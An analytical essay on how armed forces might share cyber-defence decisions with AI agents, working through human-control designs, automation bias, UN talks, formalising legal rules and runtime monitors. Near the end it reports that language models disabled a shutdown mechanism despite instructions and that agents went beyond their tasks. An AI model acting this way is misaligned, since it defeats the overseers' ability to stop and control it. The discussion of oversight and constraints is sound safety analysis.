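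Restricting agents to targets that are unlikely to change status can make advance judgements safer. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and military radars. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes, but a tank would still be a military objective. If states applied this rule to cyber operations, an agent could attack a military radar's controller but not a commercial data centre where an army rents space. Cyber forces would lose many targets that they may lawfully attack today, so the rule is probably too strict for operations that a person can follow closely. It is more reasonable for agents that operate without contact for days.

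### Should software decide wherever it does better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because fear and anger would not affect them. A similar argument could be made about cyber operations, where analysts may be tired at the end of a night shift. If a software agent cuts off fewer hospital machines by mistake than analysts do, a force that insists on using analysts accepts harm it could have avoided. The duty to take feasible precautions then seems to favour using the software.

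This is persuasive for questions of fact, such as whether the machine belonged to the hospital, because testers can compare the software's answers with the truth. Testers have no established right answers for whether the harm was excessive. They could only measure how often the software agrees with experienced people, and a high score would show that it imitates their judgement, not that it improves on it.

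Even factual scores need careful interpretation. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports a claim by Brandon Pugh, the US Army's principal cyber adviser, that the Army's monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of about 90 per cent. That figure doesn't show whether the platform is better than an analyst, since a system that flagged everything would also detect all malicious activity. A tired analyst's mistake usually harms only one network, but copies of one agent can make the same mistake on a hundred networks in the same minute.

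The standard for an autonomous agent should be lower when no person could act in time. The choice is then between the agent's mistakes and the results of doing nothing, and an imperfect agent may be the best precaution available.

### Does dignity matter when nobody dies?

Another objection to delegation applies however well software performs. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power to decide who lives or dies, even if they could choose targets accurately. On this view, a machine treats the person it kills as an object because it cannot grasp what a death means.

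The dignity argument has little force for most cyber operations. It is hard to see how anyone's dignity suffers because software, rather than a person, disconnected a file server. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, starts its case for faster decisions with cyber operations for a similar reason: they do not endanger lives directly on the scale that bombs and missiles do.

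The dignity objection regains some force if an operation could foreseeably stop a ventilator. But the patient would be a bystander, and a commander who approves an air strike doesn't consider each bystander as an individual either. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), Amanda Sharkey concludes that other weapons also offend human dignity, and that campaigners should not rely on dignity alone because it has several meanings.

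For lesser harms, such as a missed pension payment, dignity supports a more modest demand. EU data protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions that significantly affect them and to have a human intervene. It does not govern combat, but people whose service a military agent cuts off could reasonably ask for similar recourse to an official who will hear their complaint and restore the service, which would not require anyone to approve the action beforehand.

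### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is the best-known phrase for the role people should keep. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews in Additional Protocol I, began promoting it in 2013. The phrase spread partly because governments with different aims could all use it.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a philosophical theory of responsibility, which holds that people control their conduct if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. They turned this into two conditions for machines, "tracking" and "tracing".

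Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The people who run the invented network want to spare patients. An agent that treats hospital machines like all the others does not track that reason, even if an analyst is watching. If the agent checks a list of hospital machines before acting, it tracks the reason to the extent that the list is accurate.

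Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An analyst who clicks "approve" on outputs they do not understand does not meet this condition.

A system could therefore satisfy both conditions although nobody approves its individual actions, and one with an approval screen could fail both. This is a real advance on counting buttons. Its weakness is that tracking comes in degrees, and the account gives no level at which control becomes adequate. Tracing is also difficult for language-model agents, whose developers often cannot say which command will come next. (If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it may be unclear who should answer for it, a problem known as the responsibility gap.)

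### What the UN talks agreed

Diplomats in Geneva gradually moved towards looser wording. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that works by consensus. By 2025 their draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, asked whether this would let people exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target. He later moved the phrase from the draft's part on existing law to its part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

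At the final session, the phrase "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment". The order mattered to delegates. In the UN transcript, Israel's delegate said that the earlier wording, as a single concept, could lead people to read it as requiring ongoing human control of the system. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout an operation. Its delegate said that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully.

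The ICRC took a position between requiring direct control and requiring only prior approval. Its delegate said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This standard suits cyber operations well, because a force that loses contact with an agent inside an enemy network may still have limited what the agent can damage. It would rule out a self-spreading program whose effects nobody can predict or contain.

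States adopted the non-binding text by consensus in the night of 4 to 5 September. It affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on cuts, which removed references to design, development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text therefore helps designers less than it helps commanders, because the deleted words described properties that designers have to build into a system.

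A provision on changing a system's instructions also proved hard to settle. A draft discussed at the final session included assurances that only a human could change a system's targets and mission parameters, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep those assurances. According to the UN's transcript of a later preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters among the matters that still needed work. Such limits matter for language-model agents because these agents can set themselves new subgoals as they work.

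In November the parties gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Nearly 100 states had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible.

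It is unclear whether the September text covers cyber agents. According to a second UN transcript, the chair said for the record shortly before the text was adopted that the description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose. That reading could include software, if the software counts as a weapon. But the chair did not mention cyber operations, and the talks were about lethal weapons. The scenarios that the UN's disarmament research institute prepared for delegates cover air, land and sea, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Designers of cyber agents can borrow ideas from the text, but states may not have had such agents in mind.

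### Five ways to share a decision

The arguments so far leave armed forces a choice of designs, which differ in when a person decides and what happens if nobody does.

| Design | What the person does | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Says yes before anything happens | Rare and harmful actions that can wait | Delay, or hurried approvals |
| Approval of a class of actions | Permits one kind of action against one kind of target | Frequent, similar, reversible actions | The class may include cases that nobody considered |
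| Delay with a veto | Objects before a timer runs out | Actions that can wait briefly | Silence counts as consent, even if nobody is watching |
| Supervision with a stop command | Watches and halts the system if necessary | Long series of small steps | Some harm may happen before the stop |
| Limits set beforehand | Fixes targets, times and effects, then lets the system run | Very fast work, or agents out of contact | The limits may no longer fit the facts |

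Requiring a person to approve each action gives that person the most power, so armed forces often promise it. If an analyst needs ten minutes to review each alarm, the hypothetical network's 109 daily alarms would take a little over 18 hours. Three analysts working successive eight-hour shifts could cover them.

The analyst on duty would be busy about 76 per cent of the time, but alarms do not arrive at even intervals, so some would have to wait. If they arrive at random, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 16 minutes before the review starts, and about 26 minutes from alarm to decision. A second analyst on every shift would nearly eliminate the wait, but the review would still take ten minutes.

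An intrusion may take only a minute to spread from one machine to another. If each compromised machine in a network of 10,000 compromised one more every minute, an intrusion that began on one machine would reach 1,024 in ten minutes and the whole network within 14. Real intrusions are usually slower because attackers run into machines they can't break into. But when a decision is needed within a minute, hiring more people won't make a ten-minute review fast enough.

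A veto can give people less control than it appears to. Suppose the agent announces that it will isolate a machine in 30 seconds unless somebody objects. At three in the morning, an analyst is unlikely to notice the message, understand it and object in time, so the machine will usually go offline even if the analyst would have disagreed. The default when nobody responds therefore matters more than the length of the delay. For a machine on a hospital ward, the default could instead be that the agent does not act, which would amount to requiring approval.

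A stop command has a similar limit. It can end a series of isolations after the third mistake, but it cannot reverse the harm from the first. It also depends on a supervisor noticing that something is going wrong, which may be hard when each isolation looks reasonable by itself.

Few systems need one design throughout. Suppose 90 of the day's alarms lead only to a record, 14 concern office computers and five concern machines that the hospital uses. The agent could record events freely and isolate office computers under a class approval, with a 15-minute limit. An analyst would decide about the five hospital machines, which would take 50 minutes a day instead of the 18 hours needed to review every alarm. The agent could also block the outside address at once. That would interrupt a theft of data to that address without cutting the ward off from its records, though it would not stop an intruder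 from moving to other machines inside the network. Somebody would still have to decide beforehand whether the agent may isolate a hospital machine without waiting for the analyst during the fastest intrusions.

### Do reviewers notice the machine's mistakes?

Even with enough time, people may accept a machine's advice when they should reject it. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it with students in a simulated flight task. All the students had instruments that were always accurate, and some also had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it 65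 per cent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

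A little training may increase operators' over-trust in AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little over-trusted it, and over-trust levelled off among those who knew the most. The study did not test training, but its results are a reason to check how a short introductory course affects operators' trust.

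Other evidence suggests that people defer to human advice too. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the largest with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. Some automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. Either kind of deference is a problem for a reviewer whose job is to catch an agent's mistakes.

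None of these experiments tested network defenders during an intrusion, so the percentages do not apply directly to them. But the experiments show why a force shouldn't treat a person's approval as an independent second opinion. Suppose the hypothetical agent mislabels five of its 109 alarms. An analyst who examined those five without help might correct four. If the same analyst saw the agent's labels first and did no better than the least experienced radiologists, the analyst would correct only one.

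Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer such errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. A designer could also have analysts record their own view before they see the agent's. Both remedies would probably slow reviews, so they are much more practical for the five hospital alarms than for all 109.

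### How Army Cyber Command decides

US Army Cyber Command has to make these choices for agents it already runs. Its Task Force Lexington, which started work in April 2026 with about ten people, builds agents for specific jobs in the cyber force, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. In August, SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command* reported that 17 groups of agents were scanning the Defense Department's network every day. The task force needed about 45 days to train agents to copy a human workflow.

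The command treats an agent much like a new recruit. The agent trains for one job, practises in a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and must qualify for the job before going on supervised missions. If it makes a mistake, people correct its approach and send it back for more training, according to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*.

The newest accounts come from an October 2026 conference in Washington. Ceder reports that a governance board within the command decides task by task whether an agent may work unsupervised. Staff watch the agent do the task and ask whether a person still needs to check it. MeriTalk adds that every team of agents reports to its human team daily, and that the command plans to give agents more freedom as they prove reliable. All work still had a human in the loop, so the board had apparently not yet approved any task for fully unsupervised work.

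Deciding on human control task by task is sensible because it follows the view that autonomy belongs to functions, not whole systems. But "human in the loop" can describe very different arrangements. With a daily check, a person reviews what the agent has already done, unless the agent waits for the check before acting. Review after the fact may be enough for an agent that reads logs and drafts reports, but it would do little to restrain one that isolates machines within seconds.

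The command has not yet decided which responses its agents may carry out. The Vanguard USA reports that its commander, Eubank, described the open question as whether people are ready "to let the agent actually take action". Project Griffin, an Army programme for automated responses to intrusions, makes the decision more urgent.

Eubank also said that so far none of the agents had strayed, and he credited the tight framework around them. This is useful evidence about agents under tight restrictions, but much weaker evidence for loosening those restrictions, as the command intends to do step by step. The comparison with a recruit can also mislead here, because a soldier who handles 50 routine cases well will probably notice if the 51st is unusual, whereas a model may treat it like the others. The board would do better to release tasks to an agent based on the worst mistake it could plausibly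 make than on its record in routine cases.

### Is the human check real?

The Cipher Brief argues that human review at machine speed is often nominal. AI can cut the time needed to observe and interpret an event to almost nothing, but if a person has to decide, the whole cycle still runs at a person's pace, and an adversary may not wait. The article adds that reviewers who redo the machine's work lose most of the time it saved, while reviewers who don't redo it serve little purpose.

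To show the pressure for speed, the article cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time attackers take to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall below an hour by the end of 2026 and below a minute by 2028. These figures support the case for speed less than they seem to, because they concern the time available to repair a known flaw, not the time available to stop an intruder already inside. A ten-minute review of a repair would still fit into an hour if no queue builds up, though not into the minute projected for 2028.

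The dilemma is also incomplete, because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. For example, an analyst can ask the ward whether anyone is using the machine without repeating the agent's search through a day's logs. The article accepts that reviewers catch real errors in some settings, including obvious errors that AI handles badly, and calls only for honesty about which settings those are.

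It is right about that, and the experiments on automation bias strengthen its case. The US Army's tools are changing the analyst's job in this direction. Garrett (2026), in *Speed as a Weapon*, quotes an officer who says a new tool shifts soldiers from searching data for threats to assessing threats already identified. Soldiers who spend all day assessing identified threats get less practice at finding the ones the tool missed, and the Skitka experiment suggests they will overlook more of those threats.

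An armed force can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by planting known ones among the agent's proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject under normal working pressure. If reviewers approve nearly all of these mistakes, the force should stop counting the review as a safeguard and either give reviewers fewer cases and more time or reduce what the agent can do without them.

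## How is a legal or moral rule turned into an instruction software can follow?

People turn a rule into software in stages. Lawyers interpret the law, commanders narrow it into orders, and engineers write a condition that a program can evaluate, such as whether a machine is on a list. Each group has to settle points the previous one left open, and the software cannot apply any part of the rule they leave out.

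### From treaty to condition

On the invented logistics network, the rule "do not disrupt medical services" might pass through these stages:

| Stage | Who interprets it | The rule at this stage | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and ethics | Government lawyers, courts, ethicists | Respect and protect medical units, and spare patients | Agreement on what the words mean |
| Policy | The defence ministry | Do not interrupt medical care, even briefly | The duty to protect patients actively |
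| Rules of engagement | Commanders and their legal advisers | Forces may isolate infected machines, but need approval to interrupt medical care | The reason for the rule |
| Mission order | An operations officer | Ask the analyst on duty before isolating a hospital machine | Medical services outside the hospital |
| Condition | An engineer | Isolate a machine only if it is infected and not medical | Anything the data do not record |

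In this example, much of the rule's meaning is lost before the engineer starts work. Protecting a medical unit can require action, such as immediately isolating an infected hospital machine when malware is about to reach a ward. But the ministry's policy keeps only the ban on interrupting care, so the later stages treat isolation purely as a danger to patients.

Rules of engagement combine the law with military and political aims. *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*, a post from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, proposes using them to regulate military AI because international law gives no specific guidance on it. But rules of engagement can match the wording of a law and miss its purpose. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, uses the example of vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent, which soldiers may not attack. In counter-insurgency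 campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that appeared to be giving medical care, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. Software that checked only for the emblem could fire on these vehicles and still follow the rules, whereas a soldier might see signs of medical care, such as a stretcher, and hesitate.

*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) recommends that developers identify the legal duties while planning a system. That is sensible, but lawyers also need to stay involved until the end of development, because some questions with legal consequences come up only when someone writes the condition in code.

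### One rule in full

To write the condition, the engineer needs two sources of facts. The hospital's register lists the machines that staff use directly for patient care, such as ward terminals. A dependency map records which machines stop working properly when another goes offline. The engineer can then define "medical" in two steps:

- A machine is medical if it is on the register.
- A machine is also medical if any medical machine depends on it.

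The software starts with the machines on the register and adds every machine they depend on. It repeats this for each newly added machine until it finds no more. If the ward terminals depend on a records server, and the records server depends on a login server, all of them count as medical, even if the login server is in a logistics office.

So far, the definition treats every other machine as non-medical. It relies on what logicians call a closed-world assumption, that any dependency missing from the map does not exist. Allowing a third answer, "unknown", is safer. The software may then answer "no" only if technicians have checked within the past 30 days which machines depend on this one, and all of those are non-medical too.

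The condition is then:

**Isolate a machine, for at most 15 minutes, only if "infected" is yes and "medical" is no.**

If a machine is infected but the answer to "medical" is yes or unknown, the agent leaves it connected, blocks the outside address and calls the analyst. Here is what it would do with six infected machines:

| Infected machine | What the records show | Medical? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
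| Ward terminal | On the register | Yes | Call the analyst |
| Records server | Ward terminals depend on it | Yes | Call the analyst |
| Login server | Records server depends on it | Yes | Call the analyst |
| Spare laptop | Nothing depends on it; checked last week | No | Isolate |
| Old print server | Nothing recorded; last checked a year ago | Unknown | Call the analyst |
| Name server | Only office computers depend on it; checked 12 days ago | No | Isolate |

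If the agent treats "unknown" as medical and the checks are out of date for 4,000 of the 10,000 machines, it cannot isolate 40 per cent of the network by itself, and somebody will want to relax the rule. Treating "unknown" as non-medical would make the agent faster but shift the risk to patients. This choice should be written into the mission order, where a commander and a lawyer can see it, because a programmer could otherwise make it in one line of code without anybody else noticing.

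The last row is wrong. Five days ago, a technician switched the ward terminals to this name server, which translates machine names into network addresses, because their old one had failed. The technician did not update the map. When the agent finds malware on the name server, it checks "medical", gets "no" and isolates the server. Within minutes, the ward terminals can no longer find the records server and the nurses lose access to their patients' drug charts, so the software has broken the rule even though it followed the condition.

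The third answer, "unknown", did not help because it covers only gaps that somebody has marked, and nobody had marked this one. More frequent checks would make such mistakes rarer, and the 15-minute limit would shorten the outage, but neither would make the condition equivalent to the rule.

The condition is also too weak in some cases and too strict in others. It does not cover blocking an outside address, which can disrupt medical care if the address belongs to a laboratory that sends the ward its test results, so that response needs its own condition. It does forbid isolating one of a ward's three terminals, even though this might disrupt nothing.

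### Logics of obligation and permission

When software has to follow hundreds of rules, designers need a way to check whether the rules contradict each other. Deontic logic, which philosophers have developed since the 1950s, adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* describes it as a way to reason about ideal as well as actual behaviour. For example, deontic logic can express that a machine ought to be connected even though it is not.

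In standard deontic logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every situation where everyone does what they should. An act is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) applies this logic to an example with two hospital robots, one able to end a patient's life support and the other able to delay pain medication. It translates the robots' ethical codes into a form that automated reasoning programs can process.

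Deontic logic is good at exposing hidden conflicts between rules. Suppose one rule obliges the agent to isolate infected machines and another forbids it to cut off a hospital ward. The rules look compatible until the records server becomes infected. Isolating that server would cut off the ward, so in standard deontic logic an obligation to isolate it implies an obligation to cut off the ward, which contradicts the ban. The program can detect this conflict only if the ward's dependence on the server is recorded in its data. If the ward also depends on a name server and that link isn't recorded, the program will miss the same conflict there.

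Standard deontic logic does not resolve such a conflict, because it assumes that obligations never contradict each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including permission to isolate every machine in the hospital. Designers therefore rank the rules, placing the ban on disrupting medical services above the order to isolate. Someone still has to choose the ranking, and a fixed ranking gives the wrong answer whenever isolating a hospital machine would protect more patients than it harms.

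Exceptions need another addition, such as Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980), which allows rules that hold unless something known defeats them. An engineer could write, "If a machine is infected, isolate it, unless it is known to be medical." This sounds much like the earlier condition, but it would isolate the old print server because nothing shows that the server is medical. The earlier condition requires evidence that a machine is not medical, so it leaves the print server connected. Ordinary orders seldom make clear which version is intended.

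Schieman names three reasons why the laws of war are hard to formalise. The laws range from very concrete to very abstract, they rely on words such as "reasonable" whose meaning depends on a community's norms, and they have to be read together. Logic helps most with the last problem because it can combine a thousand rules without omitting any, but it cannot determine what "reasonable" means.

### Orders that a machine can read

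The most developed of these approaches comes from the US Navy's postgraduate school and the defence company Raytheon. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) take the way rules of engagement govern human forces and adapt it for robots, drawing on years of work with underwater vehicles. They write a mission as a chart of goals in a language that commanders can read and software can translate into program code.

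Each goal can end in success, failure or "constraint", which means the vehicle has detected that continuing would break an ethical limit. A constraint leads to a different next step from an ordinary failure, such as consulting a human commander before using lethal force. The invented agent might try again after failing to isolate a laptop, but it would call the analyst if it met a constraint on a ward terminal.

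Brutzman and colleagues also translate the mission into a formal description that a reasoning program can check. The program can prove that the vehicles are able to complete their goals and that they will not break a constraint in any possible run of the mission. This guarantee is strong, but it assumes that developers have defined elsewhere what a violation looks like, because the description records only whether a vehicle can recognise an approaching one. It also assumes that the mission plan has already resolved any conflict between ethical priorities. A proof of this kind could show that the agent always calls the analyst when it recognises a threat to a ward, but not that it would recognise the name server as such a threat.

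Brutzman and colleagues use a language called OWL for these checks. OWL makes an open-world assumption, which treats an unrecorded fact as unknown, not false. This seems well suited to a rule about hospitals, but it can hide missing data. Suppose the designer states that every ward has a backup server, and one ward has none on record. The reasoning program infers that the ward has a backup nobody has named, and reports no error. Brutzman and colleagues describe this kind of problem and are exploring another language, SHACL, to avoid it.

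### A hybrid of learned models and explicit rules

Logical rules must be applied to facts, and in a war many of those facts are predictions. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers propose a hypothetical targeting system that uses learned models for the predictions and explicit rules for the legal tests. The design covers weapons in general, not only cyber operations.

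The learned part lists the available attacks, predicts the possible results of each with their probabilities, and scores those results for military advantage and incidental civilian harm. The scoring model would be trained on sample results that people had scored. For each attack, the system then multiplies each result's scores by its probability and adds up the products to get the expected advantage and the expected harm.

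The explicit part applies five tests to these figures and to the details of each attack:

- **Treaties:** the attack uses no forbidden weapon.
- **Goals:** it achieves at least what the commander requires.
- **Choice of target:** if several targets offer a similar advantage, it is the one that endangers civilians least.
- **Proportionality:** expected harm divided by expected advantage is no greater than a threshold, *p*.
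- **Minimisation:** no other option has a lower ratio of harm to advantage.

An attack must pass all five tests, and the system ranks those that do by military advantage. The journal version, *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023), adds a separate component for distinction, which removes unlawful targets before the scoring begins. The paper assumes that this component works, although that would require advanced recognition of objects and situations. A commander can also delegate only some of the tests and keep the rest.

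The legal tests are kept separate from the scoring because a state may have to explain afterwards why an attack passed them, so they should be easy to inspect. The law never requires commanders to state exactly how much weight they gave to each injury, so Kwik and colleagues think a less transparent model could do the scoring. This second argument is less convincing, because a commander who gives a strange answer can at least offer reasons for it. If the system records only that a harm of 30 divided by an advantage of 60 is below the threshold, anyone can check the arithmetic but not how the harm came to be scored at 30, which matters more. Zurek and colleagues recognise this and call the scoring the main technical and moral challenge.

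A rule can also easily change when it is translated into a formula. In the earlier version, the choice-of-target test selects option X if X and Y offer similar advantage and X causes less harm, and otherwise selects Y. Suppose X offers an advantage of 9 with harm of 1, and Y offers an advantage of 3 with harm of 8. The treaty rule doesn't apply because the advantages are not similar, but the formula still selects Y, which offers less advantage and causes more harm. The journal version replaces the formula.

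A subtler problem is that the minimisation test can select the more harmful attack. An attack with harm of 2 and advantage of 4 has a ratio of 0.5, and one with harm of 6 and advantage of 15 has a ratio of 0.4. The test selects the second, although it causes three times as much civilian harm. Kwik and colleagues use a ratio because the law lets commanders reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. But if the smaller attack would achieve the commander's goal, it is hard to see why a commander with a duty to minimise harm should choose the larger one. Having a lawyer check a few simple cases would catch both problems before anyone wrote code.

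### Can proportionality have a number?

Collateral damage models have mostly dealt with physical attacks, according to the literature survey in *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (2025). *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting* (Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg, 2020) presents a model for cyber operations. It uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to several categories. On its scale from 0 to 1, for example, collateral damage of 0.21 belongs partly to the lowest category and partly to the next.

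One model estimates an operation's effects and classifies them as military advantage, military disadvantage or collateral damage, then applies if-then rules to determine whether the attack is proportionate. Under one rule, an attack is disproportionate if its military advantage is low, its collateral damage is high, and both affect only objects.

Four military-technical experts tested the model on two invented operations. In the first, malware would make a terrorist drone carrying explosives fly at random over a city instead of reaching its target. Three experts called this disproportionate and one called it proportionate. In the second, the attackers would disable a civilian fuel pump to keep a ship carrying chemical weapons in port, which all four accepted. The model's verdict matched the majority's both times, which Maathuis and colleagues report as an accuracy of 75 to 100 per cent. That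 figure measures only agreement with the experts, who also supplied the estimates that went into the model. The test therefore shows that, in two cases, the rules turned experts' estimates into verdicts that most of those experts accepted.

The definition of harm also affects the verdict. In *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, Maathuis tabulates 54 combinations of injury, death, damage to objects and military advantage, and uses experts' rules to judge whether each is proportionate. The number judged proportionate falls from 34 when the table counts only physical harm to 30 when it includes psychological harm. Statistical tests in simulations confirm this difference, but it was already in the tables, and the tests cannot show which table is right.

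To illustrate the role of the weights, suppose a cyber attack on a port's scheduling server would delay an ammunition convoy by a day, which the commander scores as 80 points of advantage. It would also cancel 2,000 ferry bookings and force 40 patients to postpone hospital appointments. In this example, 100 cancelled bookings count as one point of harm, and the threshold *p* is 1.

If a postponed appointment also counts as one point, the total harm is 20 + 40 = 60. Dividing by 80 gives 0.75, so the attack passes. If an appointment counts as two points, the harm is 20 + 80 = 100, the ratio is 1.25, and the attack fails. The attack fails whenever an appointment is worth more than 1.5 points, or 150 ferry bookings, but facts about the port cannot determine whether an appointment is worth that much. On a narrow reading of the law, neither kind of harm would count.

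The designer must also decide whether to count unlikely disasters. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that the outage closes an emergency department, which the commander scores as 5,000 points. That adds 50 points of expected harm, and the attack fails the test even with the lower weight for appointments. But Zurek and colleagues let a designer ignore outcomes below a chosen probability. A cut-off of 2 per cent would exclude the closure from the calculation, and the attack would pass again.

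Defenders of such models can reply that commanders weigh these harms anyway, and that doing so openly is better. If the weights are written down, a lawyer can object before the attack, similar cases are easier to treat alike, and there is a record of how much weight the commander gave to a postponed appointment. This is a good reply to the complaint that numbers are arbitrary, since an unstated judgement may be just as arbitrary and is harder to challenge.

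It is a weaker argument for approving attacks on the score alone, because weights go out of date and staff who want an attack approved can adjust them until it passes. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that designers can build safeguards for proportionality into a system at all. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, suggests that the judgement may be too complex for autonomous systems, but that people can set limits on time, area and payload while planning. A reasonable compromise is to run the calculation over the full range of weights that the lawyers consider defensible. If that range is one to two points for an appointment, the port attack passes at one end and fails at the other, so a person has to decide.

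Maathuis and Scharringa's *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* instead combines a neural network with fuzzy logic in the proportionality assessment itself. This may match experts' past judgments more closely, but it loses some of the transparency that makes the argument for using numbers attractive.

### Telling a language model instead

With a language-model agent, the designer could skip the register, the map and the logic and write "do not disrupt medical services" in the instructions. One advantage is that the model might see requests from ward terminals in the name server's logs, infer that the ward depends on the server and leave it connected. The explicit condition would miss this dependency unless the engineer had recorded it.

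Nobody can tell in advance whether the model will make the connection. Schieman raises a similar concern about systems that learn lawful behaviour from examples without being given the law explicitly. Such a system may learn a rule close to "never target civilians" but with exceptions nobody has seen. An instruction in plain words states the rule, but how the model applies it still depends on what it learned in training.

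Tests in 2025 found that language models given many instructions often missed some of them. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Daniel Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report while following up to 500 simple instructions to include particular words. Given all 500, the best models followed 68 per cent. *AgentIF* (2025), by Yunjia Qi and colleagues, used instructions from 50 real agent applications, each with about 12 requirements on average. The best model met every requirement in fewer than 30 per cent of cases.

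Newer models would probably do better on both tests, and a military agent might need far fewer than 500 rules. But models can break even a single clear instruction that gets in the way of their task. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish found that several models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple job, despite instructions not to interfere with it. The 2026 breaches at Hugging Face show that more recent agents can also go beyond what anyone asked of them.

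Even a very reliable model would make mistakes at this scale. If the agent on the logistics network takes 20 steps for each of its 109 daily alarms, it takes 2,180 steps a day. If it follows the medical rule in 99.9 per cent of those steps, it breaks the rule about twice a day.

The two methods fail in different ways, so combining them makes sense if the model can only make the agent more cautious. The explicit condition would decide whether the agent may isolate a machine, and a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks each action, would enforce it. The model could change the answer for "medical" from "no" to "unknown", which would send the case to the analyst, but never from "unknown" to "no". The drug charts would stay available if the model detected the ward's requests in the name server's logs, and if it missed them, the ward would be no worse off than under the condition alone.

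## How is software stopped from breaking a rule as it acts?

Designers can constrain an agent in three places. Its training or instructions influence which actions it proposes, a separate runtime monitor controls which proposals take effect, and its permissions and network access determine which actions are possible. These differences matter most when the agent makes a wrong decision.

### Three places for a constraint

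The language model that runs the invented network's agent might decide to isolate a ward terminal even though its orders forbid this. If the ban is only a sentence in the model's instructions, nothing then protects the ward. Better training or clearer instructions can make such mistakes rarer, but they cannot catch one the model has already made.

A runtime monitor can check a command's target against the hospital's register and block the command if the target is a listed terminal, whatever reasoning led the agent to issue it. But the monitor relies on the same records as the agent. If an out-of-date map shows a name server as serving only offices, the monitor would still let the agent isolate it.

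Permissions work without anyone examining the agent's decision. If the agent's account has authority only over office computers, the network will reject a command to isolate the name server, even if the model and the map are both wrong about that server. This follows the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated in 1975 and which holds that each user or program should have only the access it needs for its task.

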